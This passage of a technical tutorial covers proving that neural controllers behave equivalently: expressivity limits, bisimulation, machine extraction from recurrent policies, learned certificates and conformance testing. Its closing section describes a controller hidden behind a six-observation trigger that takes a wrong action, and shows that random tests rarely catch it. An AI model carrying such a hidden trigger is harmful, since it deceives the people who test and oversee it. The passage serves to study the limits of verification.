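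Each level includes the ones before it. H is at the second level because the end cells overwrite its bit. The earlier maze with three arms, whose doors rearrange the arms' contents, is at the third level because the rearrangements of three objects can be broken down into simple counters. This is no longer possible with five arms and doors that can produce every rearrangement, so that version is at the fourth level.

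The table shows what several types of network can represent. "Growing" means that the number of bits increases with the logarithm of the input length.

| Network | Precision | Tasks it can represent |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with softmax attention | Fixed | Level 1 |
| The same, with higher precision inside attention | Mixed | More than level 1, but not all of level 2 |
| Transformer with averaging hard attention | Growing | Exactly levels 1 to 3, given a standard conjecture |
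| Diagonal state-space model, no negative multipliers | Fixed | All of level 2 |
| Gated DeltaNet, no negative eigenvalues | Fixed | All of level 2 and some of level 3 |
| Gated DeltaNet, negative eigenvalues allowed | Fixed | Every finite-state task |

A diagonal state-space model needs only one hidden number to reproduce H. It updates the number by h′ = g · h + c, where g and c depend on the observation. Cell 0 uses g = 0 and c = 1, cell 1 uses g = 1 and c = 0, and cell 2 uses g = 0 and c = 0. The robot moves right if h′ is 1. *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics* (Alsmann, Noori and Lange, 2026) gives a construction that covers the whole second level, and this model is a small case of it.

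The same model cannot alternate between two actions forever while the observation stays the same. If g is fixed and nonnegative, h can only keep rising, keep falling or stay constant. At fixed precision, h has finitely many possible values, so it eventually stops changing. Alsmann and colleagues assume that a number too large for the format stays at the maximum. Nowak and colleagues show that if the network uses unsigned integers instead of floating-point numbers, it can count in cycles of any even length. For example, an eight-bit unsigned integer returns from 255 to 0 when 1 is added, so repeatedly adding 1 makes it alternate between odd and even forever. The benchmark paper finds that Gated DeltaNet can also alternate without negative eigenvalues, because of rounding. An equivalence proof for such a network has to specify the number format and the rounding rule.

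A transformer uses attention, a weighted average over the positions in its input, instead of a hidden state that it updates at each step. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) proves that transformers with softmax attention, where each position attends only to earlier ones, can express exactly the conditions built from the current symbol and statements of the form "at some earlier point, …". During a run, such a statement can change only once, from false to true. Each condition contains finitely many of these statements, so eventually they all stop changing and the action depends only on the current observation. A transformer of this type may follow H for many laps, but eventually it takes the same action on every visit to cell 1.

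This limitation also depends on details of the model. The benchmark paper cites a result that softmax attention can go beyond the first level if it adds floating-point numbers from left to right. If the transformer also receives position markers that repeat every four steps, it can perform R, R, L, L based on the time step, as controller C does. Restricting attention to the last few positions can also help, since *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (2026) shows that such attention can express what happened a fixed number of steps ago. In the three-cell corridor, the previous cell is enough to choose the action in cell 1, as long as the robot never slips.

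A network that can represent a task may still fail to learn it. The benchmark paper trained several architectures and tested them on sequences with up to about 64,000 changes. Models with recurrent parts handled the first three levels at these lengths but had limited success on the fourth. Transformers failed on longer sequences even at the first level, and did not learn the fourth level at the lengths used in training. Commercial models from the Gemini, Claude and GPT families did well on the first two levels, but their accuracy on the other two fell as sequences got longer, to almost zero on the hardest problems.

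### Images and text as observations

We can check each pair of states once for each observation when there are few observations, such as the three in the robot's corridor. A greyscale image of 84 × 84 pixels with 256 brightness levels has 2⁵⁶⁴⁴⁸ possible values, and there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ texts of a thousand tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. Both sets are finite, but too large for any program to go through.

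The check becomes manageable if the network first converts each image into one of a few codes and then uses only the code. To predict the closed loop, we also need to know which codes the camera can produce in each cell. If glare makes cell 1 look like cell 2, a proof that assumes correct codes no longer applies to the robot.

Proving that two controllers behave the same can be easier than proving that either one reads its images correctly. If both use the same encoder and choose the same action after every sequence of codes, they also choose the same action after every sequence of images, even when the encoder makes mistakes. This argument fails if the controllers use different encoders, or if their actions match only on code sequences that occur when the encoder reads the images correctly.

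### Networks that are memoryless only in name

A simulation relation for a memoryless controller needs no memory states, so wrongly labelling a controller memoryless leaves part of the closed loop out of the relation. Many game-playing policies are feedforward networks, which keep nothing between steps but receive the last four images as input. Such a policy is memoryless if the observation is defined as the stack of four images, but it depends on history if the observation is a single image. In the second case, the program that assembles the stack stores the three earlier images. The closed loop's state must include them, because two runs with the same current image may lead to different actions.

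A language model may keep nothing between calls, but the surrounding program sends it the transcript again each time. If we treat only the latest message as its input, the model is a history-dependent controller whose memory reaches back as far as its context window, the longest input it can read. If the program replaces old messages with a summary when the window is full, information can be copied from one summary to the next indefinitely, so the window no longer limits how far back the memory reaches.

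If a model writes out its reasoning and reads it again on the next call, that text is memory, even if an outside observer records only the actions. Storing earlier results to save time doesn't add memory if the model would otherwise recompute exactly the same values from the transcript.

It is also a mistake to assume that a recurrent policy needs its memory. *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Danesh, Koul and colleagues, 2021) reports that a finite machine extracted from a recurrent policy for the video game Pong showed that the policy needed no memory. We therefore can't infer from the architecture whether a policy's behaviour depends on history. We still have to check whether two histories that end in the same observation can lead to different later actions.

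### Memory outside the controller

A bisimulation assumes that the paired states contain everything that affects later steps. If the controller can write to a file and read it later, the state must include the file's contents. Otherwise, two closed loops may look identical in the model but behave differently because their files differ.

Finite external memory causes no difficulty in principle. *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* (Zubić, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how to build a tool with finitely many states into the controller. Each new memory state pairs an old memory state with a tool state, and the new controller calculates the result itself whenever the original would call the tool. If the tool has |M| states, this adds about log₂ |M| bits of memory. A fixed-size one-kilobyte file therefore adds 8,192 bits, twice as many as a hidden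 state of 256 sixteen-bit numbers contains.

Both the tool's memory and its rules have to be finite. Zubić and colleagues warn that a tool with only one bit of memory can hide unlimited computation if it can set that bit by any function of the whole input. A search engine or another language model behind a yes-or-no interface may be such a tool.

The closed-loop check may never finish if the controller has unlimited storage, such as the writable tape mentioned earlier. Such a tape can also replace exponentially many memory states. Zubić and colleagues prove that a controller without a tool needs at least 2ⁿ states to compare two n-bit strings, while one fixed controller with a tape can do it for every n.

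Open-loop equivalence avoids this problem because it compares the controllers without running them on the tape. If two finite controllers always respond to the same symbols with the same commands, they behave identically whatever the tape contains, and a finite check can prove it. However, the check may reject two controllers that differ only on sequences the tape never produces.

The plant can also contain other agents that store information for the controller. If an engineer models an agent as isolated when it can exchange messages with others, the model omits any information the agent can retrieve from them.

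Alexander's theorem that private memory adds no new behaviour applies to notes that the environment cannot access. Alexander points out that even the human brain is not strictly private in this sense, because the outside world can observe or modify it. Shared storage is not private either, since someone else may change it, so the model needs to include every program that can edit a shared file.

### Sampling and rounding

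In a deterministic closed loop, each state has only one possible run, so equal traces imply bisimilarity. But language models usually sample their output from a softmax, which turns the network's scores into probabilities that are all positive in exact arithmetic. If we ignore the probabilities, any two such models with the same set of outputs can match each other's steps, however differently they behave. To compare them usefully, we need probabilistic bisimulation or one of the distances from the previous section.

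Fixing the seed of the random number generator makes sampling repeatable, but the generator's internal state then becomes part of the policy's memory. Two copies of the policy can choose different actions from the same observations if one has already drawn more random numbers.

Always choosing the highest-scoring action removes the randomness of sampling, but the choice can still vary. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* notes that at fixed precision, the order in which softmax adds its terms can change the result. In 16-bit floating point, 2048 + 1 rounds to 2048. Suppose the score for R is the sum of 2048, 1 and −2048, and the score for L is 0.5. Adding the three numbers in that order gives 0, so the robot moves left. Adding 2048 and −2048 first gives 1, so it moves right.

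If a server groups the terms of its sums differently when it handles more requests at once, the same policy may choose different actions at busy times. For a language model, a tiny numerical error can have lasting effects, because one different token changes the transcript the model reads from then on.

An engineer can fix the order of operations or treat rounding as a disturbance. If rounding can change each score by at most η, an action whose exact score is more than 2η above all others is chosen whatever the order. A proof can use the exact scores in these cases and allow several outcomes when the scores are closer. If close cases are rare and someone can bound how often they occur, the bound for controllers that occasionally disagree still applies.

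### Unknown plants and changing weights

We could restrict the proof for H and K to four pairs because we knew how the robot moves and that it starts at (0, L). We have no comparable transition table for the web or the people that a language model interacts with. If the plant is unknown, open-loop equivalence still gives a guarantee, but it requires the controllers to agree after every possible history. Between these extremes, an engineer can build a model that includes every movement the real plant might make, as we did for disturbances in the section on simplified models. The result then holds as long as the real plant makes only movements that the model includes.

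The starting state includes the network's memory. Programs often set the hidden state to zero at the start of each run. If one program does this and another keeps the hidden state from the previous run, the same trained network can produce different traces from the same position.

The finite proof also assumes that the functions δ and λ never change. *Realizability for Finite State Reactive Agents* calls this time-invariance and leaves learning out of its model. If a policy continues to learn while it runs, its weights store information from earlier observations, so even a feedforward network depends on history. We can include the weights in the memory state if we know the learning rule exactly, but a billion sixteen-bit weights add 16 billion bits to that state. The proof holds only for the exact weights and software it describes, so it does not cover a new version of the model released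 by the provider.

| Assumption | Role in the finite proof | How a neural policy breaks it | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite memory | The search for pairs ends | Too many hidden states to list, or infinitely many in exact arithmetic | Relations between regions of hidden states |
| Finite observations | Each one gets its own check | Images and long texts | Checks on codes from a shared encoder |
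| Correct labels | The state includes the controller's memory | Image stacks and transcripts carry history | Treating them as memory |
| Complete state | Paired states determine what follows | Files, tools and other agents store information | Adding finite storage to the state, or comparing open-loop behaviour |
| Determinism | Each state has one next step | Sampling and changes in rounding | Probabilities, error bounds and decisions with a clear margin |
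| Known plant and start | Impossible pairs can be ignored | Open-ended surroundings, hidden states carried over | A model with all plausible outcomes |
| Fixed rule | One check stays valid | Learning and model updates | A proof for one version |

### Where the assumptions hold

Small networks with exact number formats can satisfy the conditions on memory and observations. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) trains small recurrent controllers that move around a grid, reading and writing one symbol at a time. The grid can grow without limit, but the controller's rule is finite. Training uses what an expert program reads, writes and does, but not the program's internal state.

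One network with 4,335 parameters learned to imitate a 15-state expert that can simulate any Turing machine. It was trained on 75 records from five programs, with inputs of at most five symbols. In tests, it worked on inputs of up to 500 symbols and on five programs it had not seen in training. Papazov and colleagues extracted finite controllers from their trained networks and proved that these controllers follow the expert on inputs of any length. For the networks themselves, the proof needs additional assumptions about numerical stability, which the researchers tested but did not prove.

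Methods for continuous plants assume known dynamics and a bounded region instead of a finite list of states. In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) train neural policies to balance a pole on a moving cart and to control a quadrotor drone. The policies take the plant's full state as input and keep no memory. The method first uses a linear approximation of the dynamics to find an ellipsoid of starting states in which a simple controller is provably safe, if the modelling assumptions hold. It then enlarges this region step by step, retraining the network whenever a violation appears in simulation.

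The final regions were about 6 times as large as the mathematically certified ones for the cart and 224 times as large for the drone, but their guarantee is statistical. With a chosen level of confidence, at most a fraction ε of randomly drawn starting states and disturbances lead to a safety violation or to performance below the stated minimum within a fixed number of steps. The region can still contain a few unsafe starting states. The certificate also covers safety and performance, not equivalence, so two policies could both pass and still steer the drone along different paths.

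## Building a certificate for a trained policy

We could find by hand the regions of hidden states that match H's bit in the network with one hidden number, but a program has to find such regions in a trained network with hundreds of hidden numbers.

Researchers have tried two approaches. The first extracts a finite machine from the network, so that the methods for finite controllers apply. The second leaves the system unchanged and learns the relation from sampled steps, with a separate check that the relation holds everywhere. With either approach, the proof may relate systems other than the ones an engineer wanted to compare.

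### Extracting a finite machine

Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, convert recurrent policies into Moore machines. Their networks turn each observation into a vector of features before updating the hidden state. The method has six steps:

1. Train the recurrent policy as usual, then run it and record its feature vectors and hidden states.
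2. Train two quantising bottlenecks, one for the features and one for the hidden states.
3. Insert the bottlenecks into the network, so that features and hidden states have to pass through them.
4. If the score drops, fine-tune the new network to give the same action probabilities as the original.
5. Run the quantised network and write every transition that occurs into a table.
6. Minimise the machine that this table describes.

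A quantising bottleneck is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short code and then reconstructs the input from it. Here each unit of the code can only be −1, 0 or 1, so a code with B units has 3ᴮ possible values. Before rounding, each unit applies the function

φ(x) = 1.5 · tanh(x) + 0.5 · tanh(−3x),

which is almost flat around 0. It maps 0.2 to about 0.03, while tanh alone would give about 0.2, so the network can learn the value 0 more easily. Rounding has no useful gradient, so training passes the gradient through that step as if the rounding were not there.

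Koul and colleagues first tested the method on problems with known answers. In one family of problems, the plant moves between four hidden modes, and the controller has to perform the action for the current mode. One version needs no memory. Another gives no useful observations, so the controller has to count steps. A third needs both memory and observations. They tested each version with four combinations of code sizes, and the method found the smallest possible machine in 11 of the 12 cases. In the remaining case, it produced a machine with 50 states instead of 10, which chose the right action 98% of the time.

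They also trained networks to accept or reject binary strings. One rule accepts a string if it contains an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s, which takes four memory states to check. With 16 units in the hidden-state code, the extracted machine had four states and made no errors in the test. With 8 units, it had 115 states and an accuracy of 96%, even though the original network made no errors. Minimisation keeps the mistakes that quantising introduces, and reproducing them may take many states. An unexpectedly large minimal machine can therefore indicate a poor code.

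The main experiments used six Atari video games, with greyscale images as observations. The ranges in the table cover four combinations of code sizes.

| Game | Original score | Score with bottlenecks | Score after fine-tuning | States before minimising | States after | Observation codes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 20 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 | 10–12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | Not needed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
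| Bowling | 60 | 60 | Not needed | 26–49 | 24–33 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 94–98 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 | 79–119 |
| Breakout | 773 | 25–85 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 | 27–30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 365–520 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 | 27–35 |

The smallest Pong machine has one state for each of the three actions, and each observation code leads to the same state regardless of the previous state, so the machine is a memoryless controller. The machines for Bowling and Freeway have only one observation code, so their actions depend on the time step and not on the screen. In Freeway the action is always "up". In Bowling the machine performs an opening sequence and then repeats a loop, which Koul and colleagues say is hard to notice by watching the game.

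The quantised network can fail in rare situations. In Breakout, the player has to press the fire button to continue after clearing the first board, but the quantised network doesn't press it, and the game times out. Koul and colleagues attribute the lower scores in Breakout and Space Invaders to poor reconstruction in rare parts of the games. These parts contribute little to the average reconstruction error, so the error can be low even when the code loses information that the policy needs there.

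### What the extracted machine has in common with the network

Extraction involves the original network, the quantised network and the machine built from the table. Koul and colleagues connect the first two only by measurement, comparing scores and reconstruction errors. Neither measurement limits how far the two networks' actions may differ in situations that did not arise in the runs. Even equal scores on every run would establish only equal value, which is much weaker than equal traces.

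The machine extracted from the quantised network also depends on which situations came up in recorded play, because its transition table contains only the transitions that occurred there. A hidden-state code with 64 units has about 3.4 × 10³⁰ possible values, while the Pong machines have fewer than 400 states before minimisation.

These blanks change what minimisation guarantees. For a complete machine, merging equivalent states preserves the action after every observation history. Koul and colleagues use a method that Paull and Unger developed in 1959 for machines with missing entries. The method can merge two states as long as their recorded entries don't conflict, and it can fill the blanks with whatever values make the resulting machine smaller.

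The earlier controller C, which repeats R, R, L, L whatever it observes, shows the effect. If we record only its patrol from cell 0, each of its four memory states occurs with one observation:

| C's memory state | Recorded observation | Action | Next memory state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cell 0 | R | 1 |
| 1 | Cell 1 | R | 2 |
| 2 | Cell 2 | L | 3 |
| 3 | Cell 1 | L | 0 |

A complete table would have 12 entries, so 8 are blank. States 1 and 3 conflict because they give different actions in cell 1, but every other pair can be merged if the resulting groups are consistent with each other. Merging 0 with 3 and 1 with 2 gives exactly the recorded part of controller H. Merging 0 with 1 and 2 with 3 gives a different two-state machine that also reproduces the patrol.

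H and C are not open-loop equivalent, but H still solves the minimisation problem because it agrees with every recorded entry. Minimisation is exact only for those entries. When the table has blanks, there may be several smallest machines that respond differently to new inputs.

Results from Danesh and colleagues show that this also happens with trained policies. They call a state a decision point if the next state depends on the observation. One of their Boxing machines had 1,274 states and no decision points before minimisation, and 19 states, all of them decision points, afterwards. This could not happen with a complete table, because if the next state never depends on the observation, merging equivalent states leaves each group with only one next group.

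One Pong machine likewise shrank from 383 states, none of them decision points, to three, all of them decision points. The next action depends only on memory in the large machine, while in the small one it depends on observations. Both machines fit the recorded games, so those games are not enough to determine how the quantised network would respond to a new screen.

New runs are more likely to reach blank entries when the task has random variation. For Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, Danesh and colleagues report an average score of 204.9 for a machine with 1,389 states and 147 for its minimal version, which has 19 states. Blank entries may explain part of this drop, but scores in a random task also vary between sets of runs.

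### Which memory states matter

Minimisation can also hide what a policy uses its memory for. Danesh and colleagues found that a single state of a minimal Pong machine covered frames that looked unrelated to a human observer. They therefore start from the unminimised machine and simplify only its diagram, for instance by drawing a long chain of states without decision points as one arrow. Only five of the 630 states in a Bowling machine were decision points.

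Functional pruning then tests whether each decision affects the score. It removes the branches at a decision point one at a time, starting with the least used. Whenever the machine would have taken a removed branch, it takes the most frequent one instead. If the score stays above a chosen threshold, the removal is permanent.

In all seven Atari games studied, pruning removed every decision point without lowering the score. One Space Invaders machine had 102 decision points before pruning and still scored 1,820 with none. In Pong, one decision depended on a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds. Both branches won the point, so the policy didn't need to distinguish odd rounds from even ones.

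Pruning preserves the score but changes the behaviour. The pruned Pong machine plays some rounds differently from the original, so an observer who records actions can tell them apart. The games were also deterministic, so a fixed sequence of actions that wins once will always win. Observations mattered more in tasks with random variation. After pruning, two decision points remained in CartPole, where the controller balances a pole on a cart, and 184 of 195 remained in one Lunar Lander machine. When Danesh and colleagues tried versions of the Atari games with random variation, different runs produced mostly separate sets of states, so the diagrams were no longer easy to read.

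*A²* (Lu and Liu, 2019) extended the method to continuous observations and actions. Its policy keeps an underwater platform in position against currents that can be stronger than the platform's thrusters. Each pattern of currents acts as a different POMDP, and the extracted machine became too large to interpret. Lu and Liu therefore kept only the states that occurred under several patterns and joined them by shortcuts through the removed states. In about 70% of test runs, the policy cycled between some of the remaining states, each corresponding to a thruster command at its limit.

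This explains part of the policy's strategy, but the reduced machine omits too many steps to replace the policy in a proof. Lu and Liu acknowledge that they still cannot analyse the platform's stability.

The connection to the original network is still the weak point in more recent work, including the controllers Papazov and colleagues extracted in 2026. An engineer can avoid this problem by running the extracted machine instead of the network. The finite checks then apply to the controller in use, provided every blank entry has a defined action. But if the policy uses images, the engineer still needs the part of the network that turns images into codes, and the proof does not cover it.

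### Learning a bisimulation and checking it everywhere

The second route begins with a model of the system and looks for the relation directly. Abate, Giacobbe and Schnitzer (2024) do this in *Bisimulation Learning* for deterministic systems whose states consist of integers. Their program learns from a sample of steps how to sort the states into finitely many classes. It then uses a solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true, to search all states for a counterexample.

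The relation they look for is a stutter-insensitive bisimulation. It ignores how long the system stays in a class and compares only the order in which it visits the classes. Let T(s) be the state that follows s. The program has to find a class f(s) for every state, a next class g(c) for every class c, and a function h_c that assigns a natural number to each state. Two conditions must hold for every state s in class c and every other class d:

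- if T(s) is in d, then g(c) = d;
- if g(c) = d, then T(s) is either in d or still in c with a smaller value of h_c.

The first condition ensures that all states leaving a class move to the same next class. The second ensures that the system eventually leaves, because h_c cannot fall forever. If g(c) = c, the system never leaves c.

Suppose the patrol corridor has 1,000 cells, numbered 0 to 999, and the observer can only tell whether the robot is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Controller K keeps its heading in the inner cells, as before. Its loop has 2,000 combinations of cell and heading, but four classes are enough:

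| Class | States | Next class | Value of h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left end | Cell 0 | Moving right | 0 |
| Moving right | Inner cells with heading R | Right end | 999 − cell |
| Right end | Cell 999 | Moving left | 0 |
| Moving left | Inner cells with heading L | Left end | Cell |

The program starts with the observer's three labels. If the samples include a step from cell 1 to cell 0 and another from cell 998 to cell 999, the class of inner cells would need two different next classes. No choice of g and h can fix this, so the program has to split the class. It does this with a decision tree, which sorts states by a series of linear inequalities, and adds a layer when the current tree is too small.

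Suppose the next attempt separates the two headings but makes h constant. The solver then returns a counterexample such as cell 500 with heading R, where the robot moves to cell 501 without reducing h. The program adds this state to its samples and tries again. When the program reaches the values in the table, the solver finds no counterexample and the proof is complete.

The learning part of the program doesn't have to be reliable, because the proof depends only on the final check. A bad sample wastes time but cannot make a false relation pass that check.

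To compare two controllers, one can run the method on both loops at once. The same four classes work for H if its inner cells are sorted by the memory bit instead of the heading. The starting states of the two loops are in the same class, so H and K visit the ends in the same order forever. But this relation does not constrain the number of steps, so a controller that paused for a while in every inner cell would also pass. If h must be constant, the method searches for an ordinary bisimulation, which preserves timing. The corridor then needs 1,998 classes, because an observer could tell inner states apart by how many steps remain to the next end.

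### System sizes and running times

Abate, Giacobbe and Schnitzer tested the method on programs that may or may not terminate and on protocols that synchronise clocks. A finer time step gives the same protocol more states. The table compares the method's times on one protocol, in seconds, with those of nuXmv, an established verification tool that stores sets of states as compact diagrams.

| States | Bisimulation learning | nuXmv, clocks stay close | nuXmv, clocks keep synchronising |
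|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2.5 million | 1.2 | 1.8 | 31 |
| 250 million | 1.6 | 193 | More than 500 |

The time bisimulation learning takes hardly depends on the number of states, because the number of classes stays small. One learned model is also enough to answer both questions, while nuXmv has to analyse the protocol separately for each.

For a program that may run forever, the classes show which inputs let it terminate. Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor, for example, subtracts the smaller of two numbers from the larger until they are equal. The method shows that the algorithm terminates if both numbers are positive and runs forever on all other unequal inputs. For positive numbers, the sum can serve as h because it falls at every step. From 6 and 4, the algorithm goes to 2 and 4 and then to 2 and 2, so the sum falls from 10 to 6 to 4.

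Abate, Giacobbe and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Bisimulation Learning*, extend the method to systems with several possible next states, as long as there is a fixed limit on how many. Suppose s and t are in the same class and s can move to s′. One of three things must then hold:

- t can move to the class of s′ immediately;
- s′ is still in the same class as s, and a ranking function has decreased;
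- t can move within its class to a state from which the ranking function shows that it is closer to a match.

The ranking function now depends on a pair of states, because it must measure how far one is from matching the other. The relation preserves the order of events and the choices that remain open along the way.

On programs with infinitely many states, the method usually took less than two seconds. Two programs each exceeded the 500-second limit in one of the two sets of tests. The benchmark problem of two robots that must not collide took between 0.5 and 1.0 seconds. When the researchers restricted the variables to finite ranges, nuXmv needed less than 0.1 seconds for 512 states but timed out at 131,072. Running times can vary considerably because they depend on which counterexamples the solver returns. One clock protocol took 5.3 seconds on average over ten runs, with a standard deviation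 of 11.4 seconds.

No method of this type can succeed on every system, because some systems have no finite set of classes that meets the conditions. If the search fails, the engineer doesn't know whether the relation doesn't exist or the decision tree is too simple.

The relation in these experiments connects a program with its finite model. The benchmarks are protocols and programs with a few integer variables, so the running times do not carry over to neural policies. To include a trained policy, the network would have to be part of T and its hidden state part of s. Each ReLU neuron gives the solver two cases, so 100 neurons allow up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, about 10³⁰. A solver can often rule out most of them, but the check can still be too slow for a large network. The decision tree would also have to divide the space of hidden states, where useful boundaries may be much harder to describe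 than "heading R".

### Simulation functions between continuous systems

For systems with continuous states, a function V similar to the earlier bisimulation functions can replace a finite set of classes. *On transferring safety certificates across dynamical systems* (2026) combines such a function, called a simulation function, with an interface that calculates an input for the first system from the states of both systems and the second system's input. An engineer can then design a controller for a simple system and use the interface to run it on a more complicated one.

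Both V and the interface can be neural networks. Coppola and colleagues describe a method called neural simulation relations, which trains both on recorded transitions and a finite model of the system. It produces an ε-approximate simulation, so the outputs stay within ε of each other.

The check uses Lipschitz continuity, a limit on how fast a function can change, instead of a logical solver. Write the condition to be proved as q(x) ≤ 0 for every x in a region. Suppose q changes by at most L per unit of distance and every point of the region lies within η of a tested point. If

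q(x) ≤ −L · η

at every tested point, the condition holds everywhere in between. With L = 10 and η = 0.01, the tested points have to satisfy the condition with a margin of 0.1. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* describes the same principle for safety controllers of unknown systems, where it removes the need for a separate verification after training.

The number of tested points grows quickly because the relation concerns pairs of states. Suppose each variable ranges from 0 to 1 and every value must be within 0.01 of a tested one, which requires 50 tested values per variable. Two systems with two variables each need 50⁴ points, or 6.25 million. With four variables each, they need 50⁸, or about 39 trillion, not counting the inputs.

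The limit L must also come from somewhere other than the samples. If the real plant changes suddenly between two tested points, every sample may pass the check even though the conclusion is false. Policies with discrete actions are especially prone to this problem. A robot that moves left below some threshold and right above it has a jump at the threshold, so no finite L covers its closed loop there, and the check has to treat the two sides separately.

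The relation here connects two plants, one with the controller designed for it and the other with the controller that the interface produces. This helps when moving a controller to a new machine, but it doesn't show that a policy trained directly on the second plant behaves like either controller.

### Distilling a policy into a model

For plants with random transitions, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2022) combine extraction with error bounds in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction of Markov Decision Processes*. They collect data with a trained policy and use it to train an autoencoder, which learns a finite model of the plant. Training the autoencoder also produces a simplified policy that chooses actions based on the model's current state. Standard verification tools can then calculate, for instance, how likely this policy is to reach a goal in the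 model.

To extend the result to the real plant, the method estimates the model's errors in predicting rewards and next states. Bisimulation bounds like those described earlier convert these errors into a limit on the difference in value between the model and the plant.

The guarantee is statistical because the errors are estimated from samples. About 26,500 independent samples are enough to estimate an average between 0 and 1 to within 0.01 with 99% confidence. This number doesn't depend on the size of the plant's state space, which is a large advantage over a grid. However, the guarantee covers only averages over the states that the policy visits, so the model may still be badly wrong in a rare state.

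The bound relates the real plant to the learned model when the simplified policy controls both. As with quantised bottlenecks, the guarantee doesn't cover the original network, which only provides the training data, so an engineer who wants to rely on the guarantee has to run the simplified policy.

### Checking a claimed certificate

Before relying on a certificate for a trained policy, an engineer can go through the following points:

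1. Identify the two systems that the relation connects. If one is a minimised machine or a simplified policy, look for a further proof that connects it to the original network.
2. Compare these systems with the one in use, including its weights, number format and any memory outside the network.
3. Note which plant, starting states and disturbances the proof covers. A closed-loop result may fail if any of these change.
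4. Check what the observer records. If the labels leave out actions or the relation ignores the number of steps, two controllers can pass despite visible differences.
5. Find out how the conditions were checked. A solver can cover every state in a region, and a grid can too if the Lipschitz constant has a justification of its own. Scores and reconstruction errors cover only the runs that produced them.
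6. Look for gaps in the data, such as blank table entries or codes that never occurred, and find out what the controller does there.
7. Read the error bound together with its time limit, and check whether it holds for every run or only on average.
8. Ask for the relation itself, in a form that someone else can check without repeating the training.

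## What agreement on finitely many tests shows

If nobody can find a relation between two policies, an engineer can still give both the same observations and compare their actions. For deterministic policies, one disagreement proves that they differ. Agreement proves much less. For example, the extracted machines in the previous section fit every recorded game but could respond differently to new screens. How much agreement proves depends on what else the engineer knows about the policies.

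### Tests that prove equivalence

Test results alone can never show that an unknown machine is equivalent to a known one. Vaandrager and Melse (2024) explain in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* that if the longest test has N inputs, the unknown machine may behave correctly for the first N inputs and differently after that. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of a box with two buttons and a light. Button 1 seems to turn the light on and button 0 off, but the box might do something else when someone presses button 1 four times in a row.

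An upper bound on the number of states makes a proof possible, though it may take many tests. Moore (1956), in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines*, introduced machines that work like combination locks, in which only one sequence of inputs leads to the last state. Yannakakis points out in a talk on testing that if the lock has n states and d possible inputs, the tester must try all dⁿ⁻¹ combinations. With ten inputs and five states, that is 10,000 combinations.

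Vasilevskii and Chow independently found a systematic way to choose the tests, now called the W-method. Chow (1978), in *Testing Software Design*, used it to check the control structure of programs. Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, describe the method using two sets of input sequences:

- a state cover, which contains a sequence leading to each state of the known machine, including the empty sequence for the starting state;
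- a characterisation set, which contains, for every two states that behave differently, a sequence that reveals the difference.

Each test consists of a sequence from the state cover, followed by up to k + 1 arbitrary inputs and then a sequence from the characterisation set. If the unknown machine passes all these tests and has at most k more states than the known one, the two are equivalent on every input sequence.

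For controller H, the state cover can contain the empty sequence and the observation "cell 0", which sets H's bit to R. The characterisation set needs only "cell 1", where H moves left or right depending on its bit. For k = 0, five tests are enough after removing any test that is a prefix of another.

| Observations | H's actions |
|---|---|
| 1, 1 | L, L |
| 2, 1 | L, L |
| 0, 0, 1 | R, R, R |
| 0, 1, 1 | R, R, R |
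| 0, 2, 1 | R, L, L |

Suppose an unknown controller with at most two memory states gives the same actions in the five tests. In cell 1, it moves left at the start but moves right after it has observed cell 0, so it must have exactly two states. The tests cover each of the three observations in both states, and the controller's next action in cell 1 shows which state it has moved to. The tests therefore determine the whole machine.

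The conclusion can be false if the controller has a third state. Suppose a controller behaves like H, except that when it observes cell 0 twice in a row, it enters an extra state and moves right from then on. It passes all five tests, but if the robot's wheels slip once in cell 0, the robot will get stuck in cell 2. The tests for k = 1 include the sequence 0, 0, 2, 1, which reveals the fault.

For H, the number of tests is 5 · 3ᵏ, which is 15 for one extra state, about 295,000 for ten and 17 billion for twenty. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) gives a general upper bound on the number of tests, proportional to n² · dᵏ⁺¹ for a known machine with n states and d inputs.

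A small k is hard to justify for software, because every additional yes-or-no variable can double the number of states, as Vaandrager and Melse note. If an unknown version of H had ten more bits of memory, it could have 2,048 states, and the W-method would need about 10⁹⁷⁷ tests. Peleska (2008) notes that hardware makes every system finite, but the resulting bound is far too large for practical equivalence testing. The recurrent network with 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible hidden states is an extreme case.

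The method also assumes that the machine is deterministic and that the tester can reset it before each test. Kocsis and colleagues extend it to nondeterministic automata and to automata whose transitions carry numerical weights.

### A trigger six observations long

Suppose a memoryless controller can receive ten different observations. A second controller copies it until a particular sequence of six observations occurs. At the sixth observation, the second controller takes a wrong action and then resets its memory. It needs only six memory states, one for each number of matching observations so far, from 0 to 5.

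If all observations are equally likely and independent, a window of six observations contains the trigger with probability one in a million. The probability of seeing it at least once in N separate windows is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ᴺ.

The chance that the tests include the trigger at least once is 63% after a million windows and reaches 95% after about three million. Each further observation in the trigger adds one memory state and multiplies the number of windows needed for the same chance by ten.

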